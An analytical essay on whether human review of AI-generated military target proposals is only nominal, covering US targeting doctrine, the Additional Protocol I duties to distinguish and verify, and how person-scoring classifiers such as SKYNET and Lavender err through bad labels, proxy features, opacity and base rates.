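# Automation bias and nominal human review of AI-generated military targets

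## How a strike is proposed, checked and approved

Military targeting means choosing what to attack and matching a weapon, or some other means, to it. Several armed forces now use artificial intelligence for part of that work. Software sifts satellite images, intercepted messages, phone locations and social media posts and proposes people, buildings or vehicles as targets. A human must check or approve a proposal before a strike. This check is meant to be the safeguard, but people disagree about whether it can be when the software produces a score without reasons and the reviewer has little time.

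Three systems come up often in that disagreement. Lavender, an Israeli system, reportedly scores people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. The Gospel, also Israeli, reportedly proposes buildings and other structures for attack. The Maven Smart System is American software that combines many intelligence feeds on one map, where staff can pick out targets and pass them on for a strike.

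All three are decision support systems, which analyse data and recommend an action or a target but leave the decision to a person. What that person can add depends a good deal on the procedure armed forces have fitted the software into, which is older than the software and involves many people.

### A planned strike

Two American documents describe the procedure in unusual detail. *JP 3-60* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018) sets out the targeting doctrine that all the US services share. *Target Development Standards* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2016) covers what the file on a target must contain and who must review it. The Pentagon had marked parts of that manual for official use only, and *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) reported its disclosure. Other forces, including Israel's, follow different procedures, and definitions of "target" also vary. NATO's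 doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, defines a target as any area, structure, object or person against which a force can use its means to create an effect, while the American definition requires that the target perform a function for the adversary.

A camera can show where a building is and how big it is, but what the building does for the enemy has to be inferred. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that such functions are often hard to discern.

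*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by the campaign group Airwars, describes an openly fictional AI-assisted attack. In it, software compares satellite images of a town to look for changes and flags twelve sites in a month. One is a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. Suppose American staff were handling this site and had weeks to do it.

An analyst would begin by nominating the building as a target and opening an electronic target folder, a set of linked web pages that holds the intelligence, planning and legal information on one target. The folder shows the building's identification number, coordinates and photographs, perhaps a diagram of its links to other sites, and written remarks on what it is and what it does. This folder is the target profile, the record the staff use to propose the building for attack. The analyst fills it in by stages, from basic identification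 to the detail needed to aim a weapon. A colleague who did not write it then reviews it against the standards and sends it back with comments if it falls short.

The next step is vetting, which checks that the intelligence is accurate and current. Specialists from the intelligence agencies read the folder and the material behind it, then record votes on whether the building really does what the folder claims. Under one rule reported in Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*, the agencies should not vet a folder unless it includes both a note on likely collateral damage and a note on what intelligence the force stands to gain or lose by the strike.

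Commanders may skip vetting a target, although in the 2016 manual the Joint Chiefs of Staff strongly advise against it. In the 2018 doctrine they call vetting optional and want commanders to reserve it for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or of dual civilian and military use, because vetting every target would overload the agencies. Commanders are also not bound by the agencies' doubts. Rationing scarce experts is reasonable, but it requires somebody to tell beforehand which targets the staff are likely to have misread, which is harder when the proposal came from software whose reasons nobody can inspect.

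Validation is a separate check of whether striking the building would be lawful and would serve the commander's objectives. A legal adviser studies the candidate and makes a recommendation, but the decision belongs to the joint force commander, who can delegate it to a senior officer, typically the head of operations. If the building is validated, it goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list with conditions such as a ban on cluster munitions; otherwise it comes off the lists. Hospitals, schools and embassies belong on a no-strike list, though they can lose their protection if the enemy uses them for military purposes.

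Staff validate a target once for planning and again for engagement, and a long time may pass in between. During that time they should keep the file up to date, and each command sets a limit on how old the intelligence may be. But they send a target back for vetting only if someone has observed a significant change in what it does. If the community centre had reopened and nobody had looked, that rule would not have sent the file back to the agencies, and the age limit would have been the only safeguard.

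Other specialists meanwhile match a weapon to the building and use a standard method to estimate the harm to civilians. If they expect that harm to exceed a set threshold, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The Joint Chiefs of Staff add that no one should decide on a strike by that estimate alone.

The joint force commander sees the building as an entry on a prioritised list. Staff have condensed the folder into a short brief and the whole plan into a presentation, and the commander approves, rejects or changes the list. The commander, who has the most authority, therefore sees less of the evidence than anyone else in the process. Large organisations generally work this way, and it need not be a fault, provided that someone lower down has read the sources.

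The unit that carries out the strike makes the last check before it. Its planners confirm that the building is still worth attacking and that the location is right. Crews and controllers then have to identify the building by eye, radar or other sensors, and keep watching for changes during the attack. They may well notice people at the door, but even a perfect match between the building and the target folder doesn't show them whether the information in the folder was right.

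### A target that appears suddenly

Preparation of this kind takes days or months. American officers call it deliberate targeting. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that staff identify or select too late to include in the plan. The difference is timing, and the U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* warns against equating the two categories with fixed and moving targets. A strike on a lorry, for example, is deliberate if staff can still add the lorry to the schedule of air missions.

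For sudden targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff prescribe six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A sensor first detects something that may matter. Operators turn more sensors on it to identify it, locate it and estimate how long it will stay within reach, then keep it in view. In the fourth step, "target", they carry out a shortened version of most of the planned procedure, which takes weeks. They validate the target against the law and the rules of engagement, check it against the restricted and no-strike lists, choose a weapon, estimate the collateral damage and get approval. The attack follows, and then a first assessment of the result.

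The doctrine allows shortcuts, such as running steps in parallel. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can go from detection to attack with a much shorter approval process. For the most urgent targets, the doctrine says that commanders should delegate authority to whichever post has the best information and make as many decisions as they can beforehand. The usual example is a mobile missile launcher that staff know about but have not yet located. They may have validated it as a target weeks before anyone found it, so a fast strike is not always ill-prepared. Preparation is harder when nobody had heard of the target an hour earlier.

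Airwars takes its story in that direction. A phone enters the area around the community centre and sends a text message. The machine translation includes the words "launching soon", which set off an emergency procedure, and the software matches the phone to a man of thirty called Christo. The analyst sees a risk score of seven out of ten, and seven is the score at which the system classes a person as a member of the enemy army. Below the score is the evidence for it:

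- social media posts that software has translated and sorted by sympathy
- the share of his contacts who belong to the enemy army, about 20 per cent of his Instagram followers and 30 per cent of his Facebook connections
- six phone calls to its members in two weeks
- three trips near one of its bases

The analyst does not speak the dialect and has three minutes to check the rating. The analyst looks at some of the items, skips the rest and confirms the rating. The unit's command then quickly signs off and sends a surveillance drone.

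Airwars invented the man and the three minutes to make a point, so the story is not evidence of how often such things happen. It does show how a reviewer might face many items on the screen that each look like evidence, with no quick way to check what any of them is based on.

### Decision support systems and autonomous weapons

With an autonomous weapon, nobody would have had even the three minutes. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, defines such a weapon as one that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. People choose the types of target in advance, and the weapon finds individual targets of those types. It is used at the moment of attack, whereas armed forces can use decision support systems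 much more widely, to nominate and rank targets, track them, suggest munitions and assess the damage afterwards.

An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision support system causes harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun worry that this person may become a "passive approver" of whatever the system recommends.

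Whether a system is a decision support system or an autonomous weapon can depend on its settings. The American Patriot missile system, for example, has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage the target the system has selected, and an auto-fire mode, in which the same hardware engages the target by itself. Arguably, a decision support system whose operator approves everything would differ from an autonomous weapon mainly in speed.

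Armed forces adopt these systems, as Blanchard and Bruun describe it, in the hope of making better, faster and more consistent decisions. The software would read more than any staff could get through, leaving people free for harder thinking. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, are wary of the word "support" because it assumes that the software strengthens human judgement. They find many instances where it appears to weaken it.

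Militaries have used computerised aids for decades, but the newer AI systems are harder to check. A traditional aid might calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. It gives the same answer every time, and an officer could check it by hand. The newer systems extract statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and the path from input to output is often hard to follow. A user's inability to find out why a system produced a particular output is called opacity. When it prevents an officer from redoing the calculation, he or she has to find other evidence on whether the answer is right.

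An arrangement in which nothing happens until a person acts is usually called "human in the loop". The term specifies when the person acts, but not how they review the proposal. It covers both an analyst who opens the source documents, asks for a new image and sends back one in three proposals, and an analyst who looks at a score of seven and presses "confirm".

The phrase also does not specify which human is meant. In the planned procedure alone, an analyst, agency specialists, a legal adviser, a validating officer, a commander and a crew all check or approve the target. Any of them could catch a mistake, but each may also assume that one of the others has already looked for it.

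### The argument that review is nominal

Review is nominal when the rules require a human's approval but the approval has little or no chance of stopping a wrong recommendation. The argument that review of AI-generated targets is of this kind has four premises:

1. A lawful attack requires someone to establish facts about the particular case: this target, now, by these means.
2. An AI-generated target profile often does not contain those facts.
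3. Reviewers tend to defer to the machine instead of seeking them. (Psychologists call this automation bias.)
4. The time allowed does not let reviewers seek them.

Therefore the human input is nominal.

What a lawful attack requires is a legal question, but how much a profile contains, how far people defer and how long they have are questions of fact. The answers will differ between systems and units, and from week to week in a war, so the conclusion may hold for one operation and fail for another. Deference and haste are separate obstacles. An army that gave its reviewers twice the time would gain little if they still deferred, and a sceptical reviewer with three minutes would not do much better. Both obstacles would matter less if the profile contained the facts and sources that a reviewer could open and read.

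Critics mostly dispute the argument's factual claims. They reply that the profile is one source among several, that people often distrust machines more than they should, and that officers without such software also strike in haste and on bad intelligence.

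## What the law requires a reviewer to establish

Most of the written law on choosing targets is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It is part of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, including whom and what a force may attack. The treaty's rules on attacks are the basis for the argument's first premise, that somebody has to establish facts about this target, now, by these means.

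### The rules on attack

The basic rule is distinction. Under Article 48 the parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and must direct their operations only against military objectives. Articles 51 and 52 prohibit attacks on civilians and on civilian objects.

A building is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A barracks contributes by its nature, but a school usually contributes only if soldiers use it or intend to, and it becomes a civilian object again once they have left for good. A reviewer therefore can't determine whether a building is a military objective from its type, or from a months-old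 report of how it was used.

Inconclusive evidence counts against a strike under Articles 50(1) and 52(3). If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, Article 50(1) requires the attacker to treat that person as one. If there is doubt whether a place that normally serves civilian purposes, such as a house, school or place of worship, is being used for military action, Article 52(3) requires the attacker to presume that it is not.

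An attack on a genuine military target can still be unlawful because of the harm to people nearby. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with "the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This rule of proportionality sets no fixed ratio. Killing one off-duty soldier in a block of flats and destroying a rocket launcher that is about to fire on a town offer very different advantages, even if the same number of neighbours would die. Someone therefore needs an estimate of both the harm and the advantage for the specific place and time of the attack.

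Article 57 adds precautions. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and that the Protocol does not prohibit the attack. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. They must warn civilians who may be affected, unless circumstances do not permit it. Forces must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive.

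The duty to verify matters most for the review of machine proposals because it requires the reviewer to seek out information. An analyst who has an hour to spare and reads a persuasive file twice has not done everything feasible if a drone overhead could have shown who was in the building. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks at the United Nations, follows a later weapons treaty in defining "feasible" as whatever is practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances of the time, humanitarian and military.

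### States outside the Protocol

Neither the United States nor Israel is a party to the Protocol, but both are bound by customary law, which arises from what states do in the belief that they are obliged to do it. Both accept distinction and proportionality as customary rules. The legal scholar Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, thinks the duty to verify is probably customary too, in wars between states and wars with armed groups.

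A speaker from the Israeli military, who stressed that the views were personal, told the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021) that states widely accept that customary law requires certain precautions but disagree about the exact scope and wording of the rule. In a judgment excerpted in the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) casebook, Israeli judges treated the customary provisions of the Fourth Geneva Convention as part of Israeli law, although parliament had not enacted the convention.

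The United States has changed its position on how to treat doubt about whether a person is a civilian. In 2015 the Department of Defense stated in its *Law of War Manual* that customary international law contains no presumption of civilian status. *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a commentary published by the Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy, discusses this claim. Another of the institute's commentaries quotes the department's reasoning that if fighters can use a presumption to protect themselves, they have less reason to keep away from civilians, which may put civilians in more danger.

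In July 2023 the Department of Defense revised its Law of War Manual. Under the new text, quoted by the Lieber Institute, commanders "must presume" that people and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives. In Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, the department's general counsel announced that the manual also has a new section on feasible precautions to verify targets.

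The American wording is close to the Protocol's, but arguably not the same. Under the Protocol, any doubt that remains after checking counts in the civilian's favour. Under the American wording, a commander's good-faith judgment starts from a presumption of civilian status, which is displaced by information that "indicates" a military target. How much doubt may remain is unclear. An officer could accept a high risk score as such an indication and approve a file that would still be in doubt under the Protocol's wording.

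Not all American lawyers have welcomed the change. One critic, writing for the Lieber Institute, objected that it required the whole department to follow a practice that an Army manual had described as more restrictive than the law requires. Lawfare cited an Army legal deskbook that did not extend the presumption to objects.

### Membership, function and contact

The rules for people are harder to apply when the enemy wears no uniform. Article 51(3) protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The Protocol does not define direct participation, but the ICRC proposed a definition in 2009. Broadly, an act counts if it is likely to harm the enemy's military operations or to cause death, injury or destruction, if it causes that harm directly, and if it is designed to support one party against the other. Firing a mortar or radioing the crew to say where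 the shells are landing counts as direct participation, but selling the crew bread or praising them online does not.

If civilians lost protection only "for such time" as they took a direct part in hostilities, a person could fight every night and regain protection every morning. The ICRC therefore added the concept of a continuous combat function. Under this concept, a person whose lasting role in an organised armed group is to take a direct part in hostilities counts as a member of its armed forces, and the enemy may attack them even at rest. The group's cooks, clerks and fundraisers remain civilians and keep their protection unless they take a direct part in hostilities.

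Not everybody accepts this test. The United States takes a wider view, under which belonging to the group can be enough to make someone a lawful target. Critics also ask why a cook in an armed group should have more legal protection than a cook in a regular army, whom the enemy may lawfully attack.

Under either view, contact with members does not establish membership or make anyone a lawful target. A fighter's phone will contain the numbers of his mother and his dentist. Membership is enough under the wider view, but under the ICRC's the reviewer also has to know whether the member has a combat job.

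Wolf draws a related distinction between legally determinative features and proxies. Carrying ammunition for an armed group is determinative if it is the reason the force may attack the carrier. A proxy merely tends to occur together with the decisive fact. Soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to the armed forces, so even a uniform is a proxy. It is good evidence of membership, while frequent changes of phone are much weaker evidence.

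A force can decide once that all active members of a group are lawful targets, and then ask only whether a particular person is a member. American forces do something similar when they declare a group hostile, after which troops may engage any member they have positively identified. This shortens the review of each name, provided the general decision was right. But a reviewer still has to check each person's membership, and the people nearby differ from strike to strike.

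### The questions a reviewer would need answered

Turned into questions of fact, the rules come to something like this for a person:

1. Who is this, and is the person at the proposed location the same one?
2. Does he or she belong to the enemy's armed forces or to an organised armed group, and in what job?
3. If not, what is he or she doing that directly harms the other side, and is it still going on?
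4. Is he or she wounded, surrendering, or a medic or chaplain?
5. What evidence points the other way?
6. Who else will be there at the moment of attack?
7. What would the attack achieve, today?
8. Would another hour, place or weapon spare the bystanders?

And for a building:

1. Do the coordinates belong to the building that the intelligence describes?
2. What do people normally use it for?
3. Who uses it now, for what, and when did anybody last look?
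4. How does that use contribute to military action?
5. What would its destruction achieve, in present circumstances?
6. Does it have special protection, as a hospital or a monument does?
7. Who is inside and next door, and at what hours?
8. Could the force warn them, use a smaller weapon or choose a target that endangers fewer people?

The Protocol contains no such lists, and a lawyer might divide the questions differently, but most of them concern a particular place at a particular time.

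In the fictional Airwars story, software has classed a man named Christo as a member of the enemy army because of his posts, contacts and movements, and has translated a text message from his phone as "launching soon".

The file gives a name, but nobody has seen who is carrying the phone. Its evidence of membership is the score and the contacts, which would fit a soldier, but also a soldier's brother or a driver who delivers to the base. If the enemy is a state's army, membership would be enough, whatever his role. If it is an armed group, the ICRC's test would require evidence of a combat role, and the file has none. The only sign of a hostile act is the text message, which might refer to a rocket or a shop.

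The file doesn't show who is with him, what his death would achieve or whether he is wounded. It also lists no evidence in his favour, so a reader can't tell whether the software found none or didn't search for any.

The evidence about the building is little stronger. Unmarked trucks have come and gone, which shows that somebody uses it, but not who or for what purpose. A community centre probably still counts as normally civilian after it has closed, and if so, the presumption in Article 52(3) applies to the building.

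All this would justify sending a drone to look, as the unit in the story does. Suppose the drone films men carrying rockets into the hall, a second source names them, and two days of footage show that the neighbouring houses are empty. An analyst could then answer most of the questions, even though software produced the first lead.

### Reasonable judgment

The law does not demand certainty, and an officer could fairly say that no commander has ever had complete answers to such lists. Lawyers ask whether a reasonable commander, knowing what could be known at the time, would have judged the attack lawful. A commander who checks carefully and still kills a family that nobody could have known about has not necessarily broken the law. The Department of Defense's announcement of its revised manual likewise referred to good-faith assessments of the information available at the time.

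But a reasonable commander also tries to obtain information. Wolf quotes the committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes prosecutor. It held that a commander must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate intelligence on potential targets, and must direct forces to use the available technical means to identify them. Good faith is therefore not enough, since an officer can sincerely believe a bad score. A question on the list may stay unanswered if the force had no practical way to answer it, but the force has a much weaker defence if nobody asked.

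### Who has to do the checking

Article 57 also does not require one person to answer every question. It refers to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and military staffs divide the work among analysts, lawyers and commanders. Wolf notes that Israel has responded to press reports about its software by pointing to this wider process, in which it says staff verify targets just as they would without AI. On that view, an analyst who answers only one of the questions may have done nothing wrong, because colleagues have answered the others.

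This is a good answer if the colleagues exist and have checked. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed senior military lawyers, replaced the heads of the legal corps of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and abolished teams created to limit civilian harm. Such changes don't alter the legal duty to verify, but they may leave fewer people in the process who are willing or able to raise a doubt.

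Some lawyers argue that Article 57 requires an analysis that a machine might one day perform as well as a person. Human Rights Watch disagrees. It regards decisions under Article 57 as qualitative judgments that depend on context, and holds that the law assumes they will be made by people with the necessary training, information and time. With decision support systems, a person does formally decide, so the more practical issue is what that person may accept without checking. A commander may reasonably rely on an analyst with a good record. It would be odd to require less of software, so someone also has to establish how reliable the software is.

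### Checking the system as well as the target

Wolf develops this into a legal argument. He observes that most writing on precautions with such software is about the operator's time, knowledge and biases. Wolf begins earlier, when a force decides which class of people it may attack. The force then chooses a method for picking them out, the features that will count as signs, and how many signs are enough. The software flags people, an operator confirms or rejects them, and somebody has to identify and locate each person before a strike. Since a mistake at any of these stages can kill a civilian, Wolf concludes that the duty to do everything feasible covers every stage.

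He cites the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war. The attackers had mistaken the embassy for a different building, and nobody had judged the embassy itself to be a lawful target. Careful legal review of an intended target does not protect the people in a building mistaken for it.

When software flags people as targets, the first precaution would be to find out what share of them are civilians, because nobody can judge the value of a further precaution without knowing that. Wolf imagines a more complex calculation that takes longer but halves the errors. It would prevent 100 wrong flags in every 1,000 if 20% of the people flagged are civilians, but only five if 1% are. The delay could well be worth it in the first case and might not be in the second.

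Setting the cut-off score involves a similar choice. In another of Wolf's examples, a force that flags only people who show every sign is wrong about one in 100 of them but misses half of the real targets. A lower cut-off would find more of the targets but flag more civilians. So whoever set the passing score at seven in Christo's case made a decision with legal consequences for every file, long before an analyst opened his.

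The operator's check then becomes one precaution among several. Wolf doubts that a person could retrace every step the software took in the time available. An operator could look at some of the data and judge whether the result seems right, or check a fact the software had not used. The second option seems more promising to me in principle because it brings in new evidence.

Wolf's reading is not settled law. He takes "feasible" to mean that a force must adopt a precaution when the benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage, which goes somewhat beyond "practically possible". He adds that no military disadvantage could excuse a deliberate attack on civilians. His case for requiring precautions at every stage rests largely on the purpose of Article 57, and he acknowledges that the usual examples in the literature concern whether an object is military. A narrower reading is hard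 to defend, though, because a force could scrutinise each file and still rely on software it had never tested.

Human Rights Watch reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It reasons that attackers must limit the effects of their methods and can't limit effects they can't foresee, so they need to know how a system behaves before they use it in war. It concedes that tests and simulations give only a partial picture of AI systems.

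These requirements do not inherently favour people over machines. Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why software must wrongly flag more civilians than people do. If testing showed that a system wrongly flagged fewer, the duty to verify might even be a reason to use it.

### Haste of the attacker's own making

Because "feasible" depends on circumstances, a force can argue that three minutes were all it had. This is sometimes true, as when a launcher is about to fire and waiting for a second source could get people killed in the town it is aimed at.

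Human Rights Watch accepts that operational constraints can excuse a failure to take precautions, but not if the force created those constraints itself. In its view, a force that chooses an AI-enabled method that shortens the time for checking cannot then use lack of time as an excuse. The only authority the organisation cites directly for this claim is an article by the legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo, so the claim is better read as an argument about the law than as a report of what courts have decided.

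A military lawyer might answer that speed is a legitimate advantage. Armies choose fast methods to surprise the enemy and protect their own troops, and almost any time limit is partly their own doing. Wolf's approach allows for this, since he counts delay and extra staff as military disadvantages. But he also applies the duty to verify to the choice of method. The force would then have to justify both adopting a fast procedure and what the analyst did in the three minutes it allowed.

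That justification will be easier for some targets than for others. Three minutes of review may be defensible for a launcher about to fire. It is much harder to defend for a man the force expects to find at home every night, if the only reason for the limit is that the software proposes names faster than the staff can check them.

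## What an AI-generated target profile says and leaves out

The argument's second premise is that an AI-generated target profile often lacks the facts that determine whether an attack is lawful. This is easiest to test on software that scores people, because the way the software produces a score limits what a reviewer can learn from it.

### From phone records to a score

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. A spam filter, for example, measures how closely a new message resembles messages that people have marked as spam.

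The fullest public example of a classifier for people is in *NSA's SKYNET*, a set of leaked slides from the U.S. National Security Agency about a search for couriers who worked for al-Qaeda's leaders in Pakistan. The slides might date from 2011 or 2012, according to Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, and what became of the method is not public. They describe a search for suspicious phones and don't show that a high score ever led to a strike, but a system that scores people as targets would go through much the same steps.

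The analysts began with labelled examples, which are cases where they thought they already knew the answer. They had seven phones belonging to known couriers. For comparison, they drew 100,000 phones at random from Pakistan and assumed that none belonged to a courier. That was a reasonable shortcut because couriers are rare, but nobody had checked the 100,000 phones.

They then turned each phone's records into features, which are measurements that a program can compare. One feature was the number of different cell towers a phone had used, a rough measure of travel. A second set of slides, The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), lists many others, such as overnight trips, contacts in common with suspects, only receiving calls, frequently changing handsets or SIM cards, and frequently switching the phone off. According to Popular Science, there were 80 variables for each user. The records covered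 where and when people used their phones and whom they contacted, but not what they said.

Training is the search for a combination of features that separates the labelled examples from everybody else. The NSA first tried averaging the known couriers and measuring how far each phone was from the average. At a setting that missed half of the couriers, this method wrongly flagged 20% of the ordinary phones. The NSA then tried a "random forest", a collection of decision trees that each ask a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. A phone's score depends on how many trees classify it as a courier's. The analysts tested this method by training it on six of the seven couriers' phones and checking whether it could find the seventh. At a setting that also missed half of the couriers, it wrongly flagged only 0.18% of the ordinary phones.

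Once every phone had a score, someone had to choose the threshold above which a phone would be flagged. With Lavender, officers set the threshold, according to Human Rights Watch (2024).

The NSA ran its classifiers on about 55 million phones. Popular Science calculated that a false-positive rate of 0.18% would mean about 99,000 false hits. With more training examples, the NSA lowered the rate to 0.008%, which would mean about 4,400. Both figures are extrapolated from a test with seven couriers, and they don't show how many people were treated as couriers or killed. SC Magazine doubted claims that the program had led to thousands of deaths.

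The classifier did better than chance. Of its 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were already under surveillance, while random selection would have produced fewer than one. The slides don't show who owned the other 479. Human analysts were supposed to review the results, and whether that would have been enough depends on what else they looked at.

### Errors that enter before the review

A classifier learns to reproduce its labels, including the wrong ones. An armed group that also governs a territory may pay fighters, police officers, tax clerks and nurses. If an intelligence service obtains the payroll and labels everyone on it a member of the group, the classifier will learn whatever these people have in common, perhaps calls to the same ministry, and will flag tax clerks. The usual test would not reveal the mistake, because the people in the test are labeled the same way. The service could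 honestly report a 95% success rate that counts every flagged clerk as a correct identification.

The job alone would not make the clerk a lawful target under the ICRC's membership test, and probably not under the broader American test. The file therefore contained the legal mistake before any reviewer opened it.

A source quoted by GZERO Media said that some of Lavender's training data came from the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whose staff do not count as militants. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, the legal scholar Emelie Andersin cites reports that the definition of a Hamas operative widened to include police and civil defence workers.

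The NSA's labels had a weakness too. To get more examples, the analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and kept the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. They could therefore label a phone as a courier's because it appeared in a report about one. Travel was also one of the program's features, so the program partly learned the analysts' own idea of how couriers travel.

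Even with perfect labels, most of the features are only proxies for membership. Human Rights Watch cites a 2021 book in which Yossi Sariel, the head of an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a "target machine" much like Lavender, where repeatedly changing phones or addresses could raise a person's score. That may be a useful sign in peacetime, because people who fear surveillance do change phones. But after a month of bombing, the records of families who have lost or borrowed phones and moved house look the same, and the program has no data on the reason. The phone is itself a proxy for its owner, and Human Rights Watch considers it unreliable in war because people may change numbers and devices in an emergency.

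SiliconANGLE (2016), following a report in Ars Technica, wrote that SKYNET had wrongly flagged Ahmad Zaidan, the head of Al Jazeera's Islamabad office, because he regularly travelled to conflict areas to cover terrorism. His travel may in fact have looked like a courier's.

Links between people can mislead in the same way. In *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, the lawyer Viveros Álvarez (2024) gives the example of a system that connects a person to enemy fighters because they went to the same school. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), the researcher Anna Rosalie Greipl considers software that looks for threats in how people walk and behave. Such software may flag a disabled civilian who walks differently or uses an assistive device if the training data contained few such people.

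### Why the reasons may be hidden

A reviewer could catch some of these errors by finding out what a score was based on. Opacity prevents this. It can come from secrecy, the user's lack of training or the complexity of the model, and each cause has a different remedy.

Secrecy means that somebody knows the reasons and withholds them. Viveros Álvarez observes that armed forces often do not disclose the specifics of their systems, including the training data. This mainly hinders outsiders, but it could also hinder an analyst without the right clearance, or a force that bought its software from a company unwilling to reveal how it works. Giving reviewers access, through a commander's order or a contract, could largely fix the problem.

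Access is of little use to a reviewer who doesn't know what a false-alarm rate is. The reviewer may also read a score of seven out of ten as a 70% probability that the person is a fighter. A score usually only ranks people, and somebody has to investigate a sample of those who scored seven to learn what share of them are fighters. A decent training course could teach reviewers this.

Access and training would help little with a model that is too complex to trace. Anyone could follow one tree of a random forest by hand, but the combined vote of several hundred trees usually has no short explanation. Large neural networks, which pass the input through millions or billions of adjustable numbers, are even harder to follow.

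Some machine-learning systems can be scrutinized, so Human Rights Watch goes too far when it claims that by design they do not allow it. For example, a program can use machine learning to decide how many points to give for each call to a known fighter and then add up the points, and an analyst could check the sum by hand. A force that chooses a more complex model presumably hopes for better predictions and gives up some ability to check them.

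### Explaining the score and judging the target

Engineers have tried to make complex models easier to understand. Greipl quotes an American military research programme that promised new systems would be able to "explain their rationale". Experiments can test whether such explanations help people catch errors, but we can also consider how one that worked perfectly would apply to Christo, the man in the Airwars story whom software rated seven out of ten.

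The screen might show that three points came from Christo's six calls to members of the enemy army, two from his online contacts and two from his trips near a base. That would fully explain the score, but the analyst would still not know whether he was a soldier or just made deliveries to the base.

A reviewer can sometimes establish that a target is lawful without understanding the software that proposed it. If an anonymous letter names a man as a member of a mortar crew, and a drone then films him firing a mortar, the reviewer doesn't need to know why the writer sent the letter. The software's opacity is much less of a problem when the reviewer has other evidence like this, but it makes establishing lawfulness almost impossible if the score is the only evidence.

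Explanations of a score seem more useful for rejecting a target than for confirming one. An analyst who knew Zaidan's job and saw that his score came from his trips to conflict areas would have immediately seen an innocent reason for it. But an analyst who can't think of an innocent reason may just know little about the person.

A score measures how closely a person resembles people the force has labelled as members, but legal status depends on what that person is or does. Better sensors don't solve this problem. Andersin points out that facial recognition can at best establish who a person is, not whether they are a civilian or are out of the fight through injury or surrender. In observations published with its *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the ICRC says that technical indicators can never replace the human judgment the law requires on whether a person or object is a lawful target.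 It considers that relying on a single output for that judgment is unlikely to satisfy the duty to assess all available information.

Greipl warns that officers can easily forget that the software estimates probabilities, while the law requires a judgment under rules. The output may not classify anybody under the law, but it probably influences how officers do so. An analyst who sees the word "member" at the top of a file may assume the legal question is settled.

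Even with a correct label, a reviewer would have answers to only one or two of the questions they have to ask. Software can help with others, such as how many bystanders a strike would harm, but Dorsey (2025) argues in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* that relying too heavily on computational models may displace the contextual judgment that proportionality requires.

### What "90% accurate" can mean

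A force might accept all this and still say that its system is right nine times out of ten. The value of that claim depends on the base rate, which is the proportion of fighters among the people the system scores.

In a hypothetical area with 1,000,000 adults, 30,000 are fighters. A system correctly flags 90% of the fighters, or 27,000 people, and wrongly flags 2% of the 970,000 others, or 19,400. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are fighters, is therefore about 58%. If it wrongly flagged only 0.3% of the others, or 2,910 people, its precision would be about 90%. A difference of less than two percentage points in the rate of wrong flags has this large an effect because the others outnumber the fighters by about 32 to one.

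The table adds two more invented cases. In every row the system catches 90% of the fighters.

| Fighters among 1,000,000 adults | Share of the others wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 10% | 27,000 | 97,000 | 22% |
| 30,000 | 2% | 27,000 | 19,400 | 58% |
| 30,000 | 0.3% | 27,000 | 2,910 | 90% |
| 3,000 | 0.3% | 2,700 | 2,991 | 47% |

A salesman could call any of these systems "90% accurate". The system in the first row is right about 90% of the fighters and 90% of everybody else, yet almost four in five of the people it flags are not fighters. For the second row, the figure means only that the system finds 90% of the fighters. The third row is the only one in which 90% of the flags are correct, which is probably what most people would take the phrase to mean. The share of all adults classified correctly is even less informative, because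 with 30,000 fighters, a program that never flagged anybody would score 97%.

The last row applies the system from the third row to an area with a tenth as many fighters. The software is the same, but more than half of its flags are wrong. A force that measured precision in one district, or in the first week of a war, can't assume the same figure elsewhere or later. The error rates can also change, such as when bombing makes ordinary people switch phones more often.

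To measure precision, the force has to investigate a sample of flagged people with evidence the system didn't use. If it instead compares the flags with its original labels, and those labels came from the payroll, it will again count the clerks as fighters.

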